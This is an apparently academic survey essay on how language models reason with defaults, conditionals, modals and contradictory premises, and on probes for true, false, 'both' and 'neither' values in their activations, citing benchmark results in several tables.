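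When a new fact defeated a conclusion that GPT-5.1 had accepted, the model revised its answer correctly in only 3.5% of cases. GPT-5-mini did so in 20.3%, although it labelled 95.4% of these facts as weakening the conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues argue that such models recognise the effect of the new fact but fail to act on it. However, a model can consistently label a fact as weakening a conclusion and still accept the conclusion, because evidence can weaken a conclusion without defeating it. Question order also affected the labels. Gemma 4 31B recognised 97% of the weakening facts when the labelling question came second, but only 26% when it came first.

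Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on supporting facts than on defeating ones. Extended reasoning reduced this gap to under one point. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering but still had a gap, so reasoning does not always solve the problem. Models did better when they had to decide which properties a category passes on to its members. On that task, GPT-5-mini's gap disappeared and GPT-5.1's fell from 94 points to 25.

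### "If", "might" and "must"

Holliday and colleagues gave 29 models one-step inferences with conditionals and modals, words such as "might" and "must" that express possibility or necessity. The models mostly rejected the inferences about the soaked match and the rain, as people do. This suggests they were not treating "if" as the material conditional, but they could instead have rejected the conclusions as implausible. Across all the main patterns, answers to versions with invented words correlated at 0.85 with answers to the ordinary versions, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out for these two inferences.

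Several models took both this test and the one by Kirkpatrick and Sterken. The table shows their accuracy on the uncontroversial patterns when they answered directly, and the change in percentage points when they wrote out their reasoning.

| Model | Conditionals and modals (%) | Change | Defaults (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | +2.3 | 96.0 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 83.5 | +5.2 | 93.5 | −12.6 |
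| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 79.7 | +9.0 | 78.2 | +17.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.0 | +15.8 | 96.5 | −7.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72.8 | +13.5 | 87.9 | −18.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.2 | +12.0 | 91.4 | −16.3 |

In every model except GPT-4o, writing out the reasoning improved performance on strict inferences but worsened it, or made no difference, on default ones. This suggests that doing so pushes models towards textbook deduction, as it seemed to in the experiments on everyday reasoning.

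The models also accepted arguments that most people and many semanticists reject. One comes from the philosopher Vann McGee. The Warriors, Lakers and Celtics are the only teams left in a basketball tournament, so it is certain that if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. The Warriors probably won't win. The argument concludes that, probably, if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will.

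Suppose the Lakers have an 80% chance of winning, the Warriors 15% and the Celtics 5%. The premise that the Warriors won't win is then 85% probable. But if the Lakers lose, the Celtics' chance is only 25% (5 out of 20), so the conclusion that the Celtics will win if the Lakers don't is improbable. The best models all accepted the argument when answering directly, and most still accepted it surprisingly often after writing out their reasoning. Reading "if" as the material conditional would justify their answers, because the conclusion would then mean "the Lakers win or the Celtics win", which is 85% probable. But that reading would also make the inference about the soaked match valid, and the models mostly rejected that inference. Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overextend modus ponens from simple sentences to complex ones.

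Many models gave contradictory answers about modals. They accepted this argument: Fido is inside or must be in the garden; it isn't true that Fido must be in the garden; so Fido is inside. They rejected the same argument when the second premise was "Fido might not be in the garden", but agreed that "might not" implies "not must". The rejected argument follows from that implication and the accepted argument, so these answers fit no logic that allows inferences to be chained. Almost all the models also made a simpler mistake, inferring from "the keys might be upstairs" and "the keys might be downstairs" that the keys might be in both places.

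Philosophers still disagree about whether some of these patterns are invalid or whether words such as "if" change meaning between premises and conclusion. Such a change could justify the answer to McGee's argument, but it doesn't explain the contradictory answers about Fido unless "must" changes meaning between the questions.

### Later models

No one seems to have published a retest of the same patterns on the leading models of late 2026, but related tests have found similar problems. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning about obligation rather than possibility. Even the best models they tested were often inconsistent between inferring "permitted" from "obligatory" and inferring "not obligatory" from "not permitted".

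*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tested 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, mostly with reasoning turned off. One invalid inference in the test goes from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably A and B". Each model's score is the lower of its accuracies on questions where the correct answer is "yes" and on those where it is "no", and only nine models scored above chance.

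This score probably underrates the best models. Some questions ask whether the conclusion of an invalid inference is *false*, and the benchmark counts "yes" as the correct answer. But a conclusion that does not follow may still be true, so the premises do not determine the answer. On ordinary affirmative questions, Opus 4.7 got 89% of the valid inferences and 87% of the invalid ones right.

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied conditionals with a false first part. For example, Mary said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, and he didn't mow it. Did he get the money? People answered "no" more than 88% of the time, reading "if" as "if and only if". Eight of the 25 models did the same, but they also applied this reading to "if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", even though the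 pizza doesn't depend on John's hunger.

Twelve other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, did not draw this conclusion, and Morosi and colleagues describe them as following the classical truth table. But the possible-situations account also leaves the question about Paul open, so the result doesn't show that these models use the material conditional.

### Nonmonotonic logic or an unstated premise

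Suppose a model concludes from "dogs have tails" and "David is a dog" that David has a tail, then withdraws the conclusion when told of David's accident. Its consequence relation may be nonmonotonic, so that it still accepts both premises but they no longer support the conclusion once the accident is added. Or it may reason classically from "all normal dogs have tails" and an unstated premise that David is a normal dog. The accident then leads it to drop the unstated premise, while the inference from the original premises remains valid.

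The control with invented words narrows down what the unstated premise could be. Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked models about "zarpies" that live in the ocean, and answers to such questions correlated at 0.95 with answers about real kinds. The models have no background facts about zarpies to add, but their answers could still depend on the assumption that a given zarpie is normal.

The two explanations are also closer than they appear. *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming* (2026) lists belief revision alongside default logic as a way to formalise defeasible reasoning. If a reasoner adds and drops assumptions according to a fixed policy, the relation between its *stated* premises and its conclusions is nonmonotonic, even if every step is classical. Observing that a model retracts a conclusion is therefore not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

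Fido, the three-legged dog, is a more informative test. If a model relied on a single assumption that Fido is normal in every way, the missing leg would cancel that assumption and with it the conclusion that Fido is hairy. The best-performing models in Kirkpatrick and Sterken's study scored too high to have failed this pattern systematically. If they use unstated premises, they probably use separate ones for different properties.

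Researchers could also test whether a model's retractions follow any stable system. *Standpoint Logics with Defeasible Beliefs* (2026) sets out principles from Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor for statements of the form "A typically implies B". One is cautious monotonicity: if A typically implies both B and C, then A and B together typically imply C. If zarpies typically have fins and typically live in the ocean, then zarpies with fins should typically live in the ocean. A set of such statements obeys all the principles exactly when a single ranking of situations by how normal they are can represent it.

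The models Leidinger and colleagues tested seem to fail in a similar way. "Birds fly" leads one to expect that owls fly, yet adding "owls fly" still lowered the models' agreement with "birds fly". Passing such tests would show that a model's defaults are orderly, but a classical reasoner with a good policy for revising assumptions could pass them too.

### Evidence from inside the network

Separating the two explanations requires internal evidence, and there is little so far. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) told two vision-language models that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had an invented property, then asked whether a particular bear had it. Like children and adults in an earlier experiment, the models were most likely to say "yes" after "all bears", less likely after the generic "bears", and least likely after "some bears".

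In the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, the activations for the universal phrases "all bears" and "every bear" were close together. So were those for the generics "bears" and "a bear", but the generics were apart from the universals. This is evidence that the network distinguishes generics from "all", even if models often ignore the difference when asked about deduction. But Padmanabhan and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so they do not claim that these representations cause the answers.

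*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) uses interventions to locate the part of the activations responsible for passing a property from a category to its members. No published study seems to have traced how an exception cancels such an inference.

An experiment could start with a model that concludes that David has a tail and look for an internal state that represents David as a normal dog. The unstated-premise explanation would gain support if changing that state removed the conclusion while the model still treated both stated premises as true. If the news of the accident blocked the step from "dog" to "tail" without acting through any such state, the network would work more like Leitgeb's inhibition nets, whose link to nonmonotonic logic is already proved.

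## What models do with contradictory premises

David's accident cancels the conclusion that he has a tail, but it doesn't contradict the generic "dogs have tails". The candidate logics differ much more when one premise directly contradicts another.

### A test with four questions

Suppose a prompt gives a model four premises:

- A: the bridge is open.
- Not-A: the bridge is not open.
- D: today is Sunday.
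- If D then E: if today is Sunday, the toll is free.

The model must judge whether each of four statements follows from the premises: E (the toll is free), C (Anna owns a bicycle), A, and not-A. The premises are unrelated to C.

All four follow by explosion in classical and intuitionistic logic, as do the conclusions that the toll is not free and that Anna does not own a bicycle.

In a paraconsistent logic, A and not-A both follow, because every premise follows from itself, but C does not. If A is both true and false, C is false, and D, E and the conditional are true, then every premise is at least true but C is not. E follows if the conditional supports modus ponens. LP's material conditional does not, so with it E does not follow, even though the contradiction has nothing to do with Sundays or tolls.

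Rescher and Manor's approach uses the maximal consistent subsets of the premises. *Inference of Abstraction for Grounded Predicate Logic* (2025) defines a consistent subset as maximal if adding any other premise would make it inconsistent. The bridge example has two such subsets, one without A and one without not-A. The cautious version of the method accepts only what follows from both, so it accepts E but neither A nor not-A.

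Theories of belief revision describe how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new information conflicts with them. The standard theory is AGM, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) explains that under AGM, the reasoner believes the new statement after revision, and its beliefs do not explode as long as that statement could be true. Changes should also be as small as possible, according to the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026). Someone who thought the bridge was open and then learns that it isn't should therefore give up A but keep D, the conditional and E. If all the premises arrive together, AGM does not determine which of the pair counts as new. The reasoner could also give up both, because AGM allows contraction. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026)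 describes contraction as removing a belief without asserting its negation.

| Approach | E | C | A | Not-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical and intuitionistic logic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Paraconsistent logic whose conditional supports modus ponens | yes | no | yes | yes |
| LP with the material conditional | no | no | yes | yes |
| All maximal consistent subsets | yes | no | no | no |
| Belief revision | yes | no | only if not-A goes | only if A goes |

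E is a poor test because nearly every approach accepts it. C separates classical and intuitionistic logic from the rest, and A and not-A separate most of the others. However, a model that accepts A may only be repeating a sentence from the prompt. It would help to add two rules, "if the bridge is open, the buses run" and "if the bridge is not open, the ferry runs". A paraconsistent reasoner who can use modus ponens concludes that both the buses and the ferry run. A cautious reasoner concludes neither, and one who revises concludes only one.

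No published study seems to have asked a language model all four questions. Most experiments ask a single question that depends on the contradiction, and researchers count the answer as correct if the model declines to draw the conclusion.

### Contradictions inside a chain of rules

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models on chains of rules such as "if X₀ then X₁", with meaningless words in place of the letters. Given X₀, most models could follow a chain of 128 rules almost perfectly. In the contradiction test, the models received a chain of five rules from X₀ to X₅, at least one irrelevant rule, and the statement that X₂ is false. They had to say whether X₅ was "True", "False" or "Indeterminate".

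Islam and colleagues counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. The seven instruction-tuned models, which responded without reasoning at length, usually answered "True". Six of them scored 0%, and the seventh was right once in 320 trials. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

These scores are weak evidence about a model's logic, because "True" is a defensible answer. In a paraconsistent logic whose conditional supports modus ponens, X₅ follows from the chain and its negation does not. In classical logic, both follow. The cautious subset method gives "Indeterminate". Dropping "X₂ is false" removes the contradiction, but so does dropping X₀ or either of the first two rules, after which X₅ no longer follows. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that "Indeterminate" is a scoring convention and that the prompt never told models to use it for conflicting premises.

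"True" was also the correct answer to every question without a contradiction, so a program that always answered "True" would score 100% on the plain chains and 0% on the contradictory ones, as Gemma 3 27B did.

The position of the contradiction is more informative, because the order of the premises does not affect what follows from them in any of the candidate logics. One version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama 8B answered "Indeterminate" in 90% of trials when "X₂ is false" came last and in 55% when it came first. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 60% and 25%. A reasoner that gives priority to the latest information would show this pattern, since it would keep "X₂ is false" when that came last and trust the chain when the chain came last. But two larger reasoning models did better when the contradiction came first, and each of these figures is based on only 20 trials.

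An earlier study allowed models an even narrower range of answers. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) trained three small models (BERT, Qwen2-1.5B and TinyLlama) on puzzles about a person called Anne. She is green or blue, and a series of rules implies that she is cold, rough, young and nice. The models answered every question about these puzzles correctly, but their accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers added "Anne is not cold or not nice", which contradicts the other premises.

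The researchers call this failure "logic inertia", meaning that a model keeps following a familiar chain of deduction after its premises have become inconsistent. But the models could answer only "True" or "False", so a model that detected the contradiction could not report it. The expected answer to all four questions, including whether Anne is cold, was "False", which makes sense only if "False" means "do not draw this conclusion". Classical logic and a paraconsistent logic with modus ponens both support the answers that the researchers marked as wrong.

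Bao, Fu and Witbrock also trained a model to check the premises for contradictions, in writing, before applying any rule. Training on examples brought accuracy on the contradictory puzzles to 70.5%. Further training that rewarded the model for stopping when it found a contradiction raised this to 100%, with no loss of accuracy on the original puzzles. All the puzzles came from one template, so it is unclear how general the skill is. Still, the result suggests that training can teach a model to stop at a contradiction, much as it can teach a model when to refuse a request. If so, whether a model stops is weak evidence about its consequence relation.

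### When models can report a contradiction

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, gave models descriptions of where fictional places lie relative to one another. For example, one place might be five units east and two units north of another. The descriptions could not all be true, and models had to either work out the direction from one place to another or answer "INCONSISTENT".

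The table compares their success with a score for how far their answers differed from the correct map when the descriptions were consistent. The two numbers in the last column are for east–west and north–south comparisons, and lower is better.

| Model | Contradictions flagged (%) | Inconsistency score on consistent maps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 | 73 / 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 81 / 74 |
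| DeepSeek-R1 | 58 | 27 / 26 |
| o1-mini | 91 | 6 / 6 |
| o4-mini | 99 | 0 / 3 |

The models that could add up the distances also found most of the contradictions. GPT-4o did badly at both, so its 15% probably reflects poor arithmetic more than tolerance of contradictions, since a model has to derive a contradiction before it can tolerate it.

The best models' scores need a control, because all 380 test questions involved contradictory descriptions and a model that always answered "INCONSISTENT" would have scored 100%. There are also 380 ordered pairs among 20 places, so the questions may all come from one map.

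More recent models can recognise contradictions that they do not mention while solving a problem. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, gave six models American tax cases and asked for the tax due, or "null" if the facts did not determine it. They removed a necessary number, such as the taxpayer's income, from 78 cases, and to 108 they added a statement that contradicted another, for example that a couple file jointly when they were already described as filing separately.

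GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus were accurate on the original cases. When a number was missing, they answered "null" in 27% to 92% of cases and almost never gave the original answer. When the facts conflicted, they answered "null" in 0% to 15% of cases and gave an answer within 10% of the original in 63% to 76%.

The researchers then asked the same models to check the facts without calculating anything. The models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the original cases. GPT-5 mini, for example, had calculated a tax of $6,621 for a couple who filed both jointly and separately. When asked to check the same text, it identified the conflict.

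This shows that the models can detect such contradictions, but it remains unclear whether they do so while calculating. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing number leaves a step of the calculation with no input, whereas a contradiction supplies two, so the model can always continue by using either one. Repeated runs gave conflicting answers in only 11% to 35% of the contradictory cases, which suggests that the models did not choose between the statements at random. However, most of the models ran with random sampling turned off, which could also explain the consistency.

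The checks also caught strict conflicts more often than looser ones. The four models flagged at least 95% of the contradictions about joint and separate filing, but only 30% to 59% of the cases that combined "has a child" with "no dependents". A child counts as a dependent for tax purposes only under certain conditions, so some of these cases may not be contradictions.

### Harder contradictions and newer models

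Two statements about joint and separate filing can contradict each other directly, but often a contradiction appears only when many constraints are combined. Even strong models miss many contradictions of this second kind. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5, o1 and other reasoning models recognised unsatisfiable formulas more often than other models, but that their accuracy fell sharply as the formulas grew. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on only 16.8% of the unsatisfiable problems in *MathConstraint* (2026). *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) found that Llama 3 70B wrongly called 80% of difficult unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable.

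When models in the *MathConstraint* tests called contradictory formulas satisfiable, they often gave a specific solution that violated the constraints. These errors came from failed attempts to find an ordinary classical solution, rather than from following LP, which never counts a list of clauses as unsatisfiable.

No one seems to have published a test of plainly contradictory premises on the leading models of late 2026. Sadowski and Chudziak's tests included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which flagged 69% and 77% of the contradictions when asked to check for them. Both models calculated the tax correctly in under a third of the original cases, so it is hard to tell why they sometimes answered "null" to the contradictory ones.

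Conflicts between defaults are milder than contradictory premises, because the facts are consistent. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the Claude models were right more than 80% of the time on questions like the one about Nixon, where the expected answer is that nothing follows. GPT-4 models ranged from below chance to 100%. Of all the questions in these studies, these come closest to testing whether a model accepts A or not-A when it has grounds for both. The better models accepted neither, as a cautious reasoner would.

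### Explaining a contradiction away

People who hear two conflicting statements often look for a way both could be true. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) gives the example of Cassie, who hates coffee but buys it every day. Both statements can be true if she buys it for her coworkers.

The researchers asked 13 models to write such explanations for 195 pairs of sentences. Another language model judged whether each explanation was consistent with the first sentence and, together with it, made the second one follow. The largest GPT-5.6 model did best, scoring 62.6% when it reasoned before answering and 62.1% when it didn't. Across all 13 models, an answer twice as long had 44% lower odds of success, after the researchers allowed for how contradictory people found each pair.

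These figures are approximate, because the judging model agreed with the two human judges on 82% of the explanations where the humans agreed with each other. The results also may not apply to direct contradictions such as "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is not open", because the pairs tested were debatable. On average, 62% of human annotators had labelled a pair as a contradiction.

Even so, explaining away a contradiction can make the four-question test misleading. A model that assumes the bridge is open to pedestrians but not to cars can accept A, not-A and E and reject C, which is the pattern predicted for a paraconsistent logic with modus ponens. Yet its reasoning may be entirely classical, because the premises are consistent on this reading. To rule this out, researchers would have to use meaningless words, as Islam and colleagues did, or state that both sentences concern the same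 traffic at the same time.

### What follows and what to infer

None of these studies found models drawing arbitrary conclusions from a contradiction. This might suggest that the models' reasoning is paraconsistent, and philosophers have made a similar argument about people. Graham Priest and colleagues note that Niels Bohr's theory of the atom was inconsistent, yet physicists did not infer everything about electrons from it, and conclude that whatever mechanism of inference the physicists used was arguably paraconsistent.

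The argument leaves out the philosopher Gilbert Harman's distinction between what follows from a set of beliefs, which logic describes, and what a person should infer from them. If someone's beliefs entail something absurd, the sensible response may be to give up one of the beliefs rather than accept the conclusion, and the entailment doesn't determine which response is right. A classical reasoner can therefore agree that the premises about the bridge entail that Anna owns a bicycle without believing that she does.

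In *Explosion and Reasoning*, Sgaravatti (2025) develops this reply against a more careful version of the argument, which assumes that people have at least a weak reason to believe whatever follows from their beliefs. If explosion is valid, anyone with inconsistent beliefs has some reason to believe that the moon is made of cheese. This seems absurd, so on this argument explosion must be invalid.

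Sgaravatti doubts the assumption but argues that, even if true, it does not refute explosion. To infer C from A and not-A by explosion, a reasoner must be at least implicitly aware of the inference's form. But anyone aware of that form can see that the same steps would have led to not-C. The method could just as easily produce a false belief, so a competent reasoner would not rely on it. Sgaravatti calls such reasons "inert" because any attempt to use them fails. This explains why people do not draw arbitrary conclusions, whether or not explosion is valid.

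A defender of paraconsistent logic can reply that the invalidity of explosion is still the better explanation. Sgaravatti answers that it adds a commitment the facts do not require, and may not even be enough to explain them. Most paraconsistent logicians accept classical reasoning in consistent contexts, so someone who mistakes inconsistent material for consistent material would be entitled to infer anything, but people who make this mistake don't do so either.

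The argument applies only partly to language models, since a model need not be a competent reasoner in this sense, but its main point still holds. Models learn from text by people who rarely draw arbitrary conclusions from contradictions, and a model that imitates them will rarely do so either, whatever consequence relation it uses, if any.

There is some evidence that models accept explosion when asked whether an argument is valid. The reasoning models that Ozeki and colleagues tested almost always accepted arguments like the one about 2 + 2 and the blue car. These arguments are close to explosion because they in effect derive an arbitrary statement from a premise and the supposition that the premise is false.

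Sequent-Prover, a small model that translates problems for an automatic solver based on classical logic, uses explosion to detect contradictory premises. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a case in which the solver could refute both a hypothesis and its negation. The model treated this as a sign that something was wrong, had the solver check the premises alone, and reported that they contained a contradiction. In a similar case it answered "Uncertain". Although a contradiction entails everything in classical logic, the model did not draw an arbitrary conclusion in either case.

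### Telling the explanations apart

Sgaravatti also proposes a weaker principle, that classical reasoners have some reason to believe whatever follows from any consistent subset of their beliefs. In the bridge example, this principle supports A, not-A and E but not C. A classical reasoner who followed it would therefore give the same four answers as a paraconsistent one.

The difference appears when the reasoner uses its conclusions as premises. "The bridge is open" alone entails "the bridge is open or Anna owns a bicycle". The second sentence is consistent with "the bridge is not open", so a reasoner that adds it to its beliefs can combine the two and conclude that Anna owns a bicycle. Alan Turing made much the same objection to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had suggested not drawing any conclusions from a contradiction. Turing replied that one could get any conclusion one liked "without going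 through the contradiction".

This matters for models that write out their reasoning, because each conclusion becomes part of their input. Researchers could take a model through the two steps and see where it stops. If it accepts the "or" statement but rejects the step from that statement and not-A to C, while accepting disjunctive syllogism when the premises are consistent, it is treating contradictory premises as LP does. If it accepts both steps as valid but still does not accept C, it is behaving like Sgaravatti's classical reasoner.

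Both of these differ from a model that ignores one of the premises. Tolerating a contradiction means using both sides without drawing arbitrary conclusions. A model that ignores "the bridge is not open" also avoids arbitrary conclusions, but only because it is in effect reasoning from consistent premises. Its answers should stay the same when researchers delete that sentence from the prompt. Given the extra rules about buses and the ferry, it should conclude only that the buses run.

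In the tax cases, the models usually gave the same answer with the contradictory statement as without it, which looks more like ignoring the statement than tolerating the contradiction. They might instead have detected the conflict and resolved it without reporting it, as in belief revision. The models returned only a number, so their answers can't be used to tell these possibilities apart. Researchers could train a probe to detect conflicts while a model checks the facts, then apply it while the same model calculates the tax. If the probe found a conflict there too, they could change the activations it reads and see whether the model then answers "null".

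## Statements a model treats as both true and false, or as neither

A model can contradict itself even when its prompt is consistent, for example by accepting a statement in one answer and rejecting it in another. It can also lack any information about whether a statement is true. The paraconsistent logic LP has a truth value "both" for the first case, and Belnap–Dunn logic adds "neither" for the second, so these cases are natural places to look for a non-classical truth value in a network.

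The probes that researchers use to find two-way truth directions cannot detect such a value. They sort statements by the sign of a single score, so even a statement about an invented city has to go on one side. A score near zero is ambiguous, since the network may have no information or the probe may simply work badly. It also cannot separate "both" from "neither". Suppose the score is the support for a statement minus the support against it:

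- true, (1, 0), scores 1
- false, (0, 1), scores −1
- both, (1, 1), scores 0
- neither, (0, 0), scores 0

Separating all four values takes at least two scores.

### Probes with a third class

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trace the problem to the assumption that P(A) = 1 − P(not-A), where P is the support that a model's knowledge gives a statement. They define a statement as true for a model if P(A) reaches a threshold, false if P(not-A) does, and neither if both fall short. Both could also reach their thresholds, but the study has no class for that case.

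The researchers used statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For the "neither" class they made up names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They trained three probes on each of 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each probe separates one class from the other two, and a final step turns the three scores into probabilities.

Two-way probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even when allowed to abstain. The three-way method did better and transferred better to new topics. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which suggests networks do not store truth and falsehood as two ends of one scale.

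Moving activations along the "true" direction made the correct ending of a sentence more probable relative to a random ending. The standardised effect was 0.44, compared with 0.16 for the simplest two-way probe. But Bürger and colleagues' probe, which also has no third class, reached 0.41. The interventions used only directions for truth, so they don't show that the models use the "neither" signal.

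That signal may only be a response to unfamiliar names. Even if it represents missing knowledge, classical logic allows for that. Someone who knows nothing about Staakess, but assumes that it exists, can still accept the statement "Staakess is in Marbate or it isn't." In Belnap–Dunn logic, if "Staakess is in Marbate" has the value neither, so does this "or" statement. Three-way probes could test for this difference, but the study covered only simple statements.

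Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used the same models and method to test how firmly the data determine which statements count as true. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled one group of the other items as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many of its judgments changed. The groups were invented statements, statements from fiction such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and random vectors.

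| Relabelled as true | Cities: judgments changed (%) | Medicines (%) | Word meanings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statements | 4.8 | 12.2 | 40.6 |
| Fictional statements | 1.1 | 1.3 | 8.2 |
| Random vectors | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7.3 |

Only the probe changed in these tests, while the models' activations stayed the same, although Dies and colleagues interpret the large changes as weaknesses in how the models represent truth. Activations for invented statements lie close to those for true ones, at an average distance of 0.58 for cities, compared with 2.28 for fiction, so labelling invented statements as true pushes the probe's boundary into a crowded region. The word-meaning data also contained 3,500 invented statements and only 2,469 true ones, so most of the "true" class was invented after relabelling. The number of invented statements can't be the whole explanation, because the medicine data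 had relatively few and still showed more changes than the city data.

In the networks' internal representations, fictional statements lie far from unfamiliar, invented ones, as well as from true and false ones. A logic with a single value "neither" would treat fictional and invented statements alike, but the networks seem to distinguish them.

### Contradictions and paradoxes

Some statements are hard to classify even with full knowledge. "This sentence is false" is false if it is true, and true if it is false. The logic LP can treat it as both true and false, while some logicians prefer to treat it as neither.

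In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small model, on such statements. The 85 prompts came from 17 cases, each with an original statement, three rewordings and a coherent control. One original describes a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and its control describes a square inside a circle. The model had to classify each statement as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined.

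The model gave the expected label for 47 prompts (55.3%). It labelled 31 of the 32 paradoxes correctly, but it also applied "paradox" to 12 of the 24 contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls. Lee concludes that the model detected that something was wrong more readily than it identified the problem.

A probe on the residual stream separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 at layer 18. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5. Each test used cases absent from the probe's training data. Classifiers that used only the length or wording of the statements scored at most 0.54, and the model's own labels, reduced to the same two classes, scored 0.67. So the network seems to have had more information about coherence than its answers showed.

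Lee does not treat this as a concept of impossibility. The study used one model and one prompt template, and did not change any activations to test whether the model uses the information the probe detects. All the coherent statements were controls, so the probe may have learned some other difference between controls and originals. The incoherent statements include contradictions, paradoxes and puzzles such as whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced. No candidate logic gives all of these the same truth value, so the probe's direction can't represent a truth value in any of them.

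The experiment also lacked coherent but false statements, such as "Paris is in Japan". Lee's later version of the study needs this comparison to support its title, *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language*. Improbable statements would be another useful control. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes experiments that compared several open models' internal states for commonplace, improbable and impossible sentences.

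Jansma's *Truth is not a direction* also uses paradoxes to show that no probe can capture truth completely, adapting an argument by the logician Alfred Tarski. A simple version uses the sentence "The probe classifies this sentence as false." If the probe classifies it as true, it is false, and if the probe classifies it as false, it is true. Adding a third class, "neither", doesn't solve the problem. If the probe puts the sentence "The probe does not classify this sentence as true" in that class, the sentence is true and the probe has missed it. The same argument applies to any fixed procedure for sorting sentences, and it gives no reason to distrust a probe on ordinary factual sentences, such as those about Paris.

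A sentence can also sound absurd without being contradictory. The philosopher G. E. Moore gave the example "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." This can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 models whether a speaker who said such things made sense. Overall, the models accepted ordinary sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and contradictions least. When the speaker was only reading the statement aloud from a worksheet before adding a comment, acceptance of Moore's sentences rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by 6 and 15 points respectively. Most of these models therefore distinguished contradictions from sentences that are merely odd to assert, which a coherence probe could easily fail to do.

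### Asking a model to verify and to refute

A four-valued test needs two separate judgments. In *Sound and Complete Neuro-symbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) get them by asking a model, in separate prompts, whether an answer to a question is correct and whether it can be refuted. The model ends its response to the first prompt with "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY", and to the second with "REFUTED" or "CANNOT REFUTE". The researchers repeat each prompt, take the majority verdict, and combine the two verdicts into a pair.

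Here is how each value could arise:

| Statement | Verification | Refutation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | verified | cannot refute | true, (1, 0) |
| Lyon is the capital of France | cannot verify | refuted | false, (0, 1) |
| A tomato is a vegetable | verified, because cooks use it as one | refuted, because botanists call it a fruit | both, (1, 1) |
| America was discovered in 1492 | cannot verify | cannot refute | neither, (0, 0) |

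The last row is an example from the paper. The model did not verify the statement because the statement leaves out earlier human discovery of the Americas, and did not refute it because it fits a European perspective. Allen and colleagues interpret this as a gap in the model's knowledge, but the model clearly had the relevant historical information. The difficulty came from the word "discovered", which can mean two things. The same facts could just as easily have led the model to both verify and refute the statement.

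The researchers tested three larger models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three smaller ones from the same families. The questions came from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and SimpleQA, which covers short facts.

| Questions and models | True (%) | False (%) | Both (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger | 21.1 | 37.8 | 30.1 | 11.0 |
| GPQA, smaller | 19.2 | 31.2 | 29.9 | 19.7 |
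| SimpleQA, larger | 22.8 | 35.7 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| SimpleQA, smaller | 23.3 | 26.6 | 30.1 | 20.0 |

The models both verified and refuted about 30% of the answers. Most of these contradictory verdicts could come from models often going along with whatever the prompt invites them to do, rather than from conflicting information about particular statements, so they may not be strong evidence for a value "both". On GPQA, the smaller models verified 49.1% of the answers and refuted 61.1%. If the two verdicts were independent, they would coincide in 0.491 × 0.611, or 30.0%, of cases, and the actual figure was 29.9%. For the larger models, independent verdicts would coincide in 34.8% of cases, and the actual figure was 30.1%. Pooling models with different habits may hide some of the relationship between the verdicts.

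Allen and colleagues also report that the method is more accurate than asking once whether an answer is correct. On GPQA, the larger models' macro F1, an accuracy score that gives equal weight to true and false, rose from 0.633 to 0.699. But the new score covers only the 59% of answers that the method labeled true or false, while the old one covers all of them, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out the hardest questions. A fairer comparison would let the single-question method skip as many answers.

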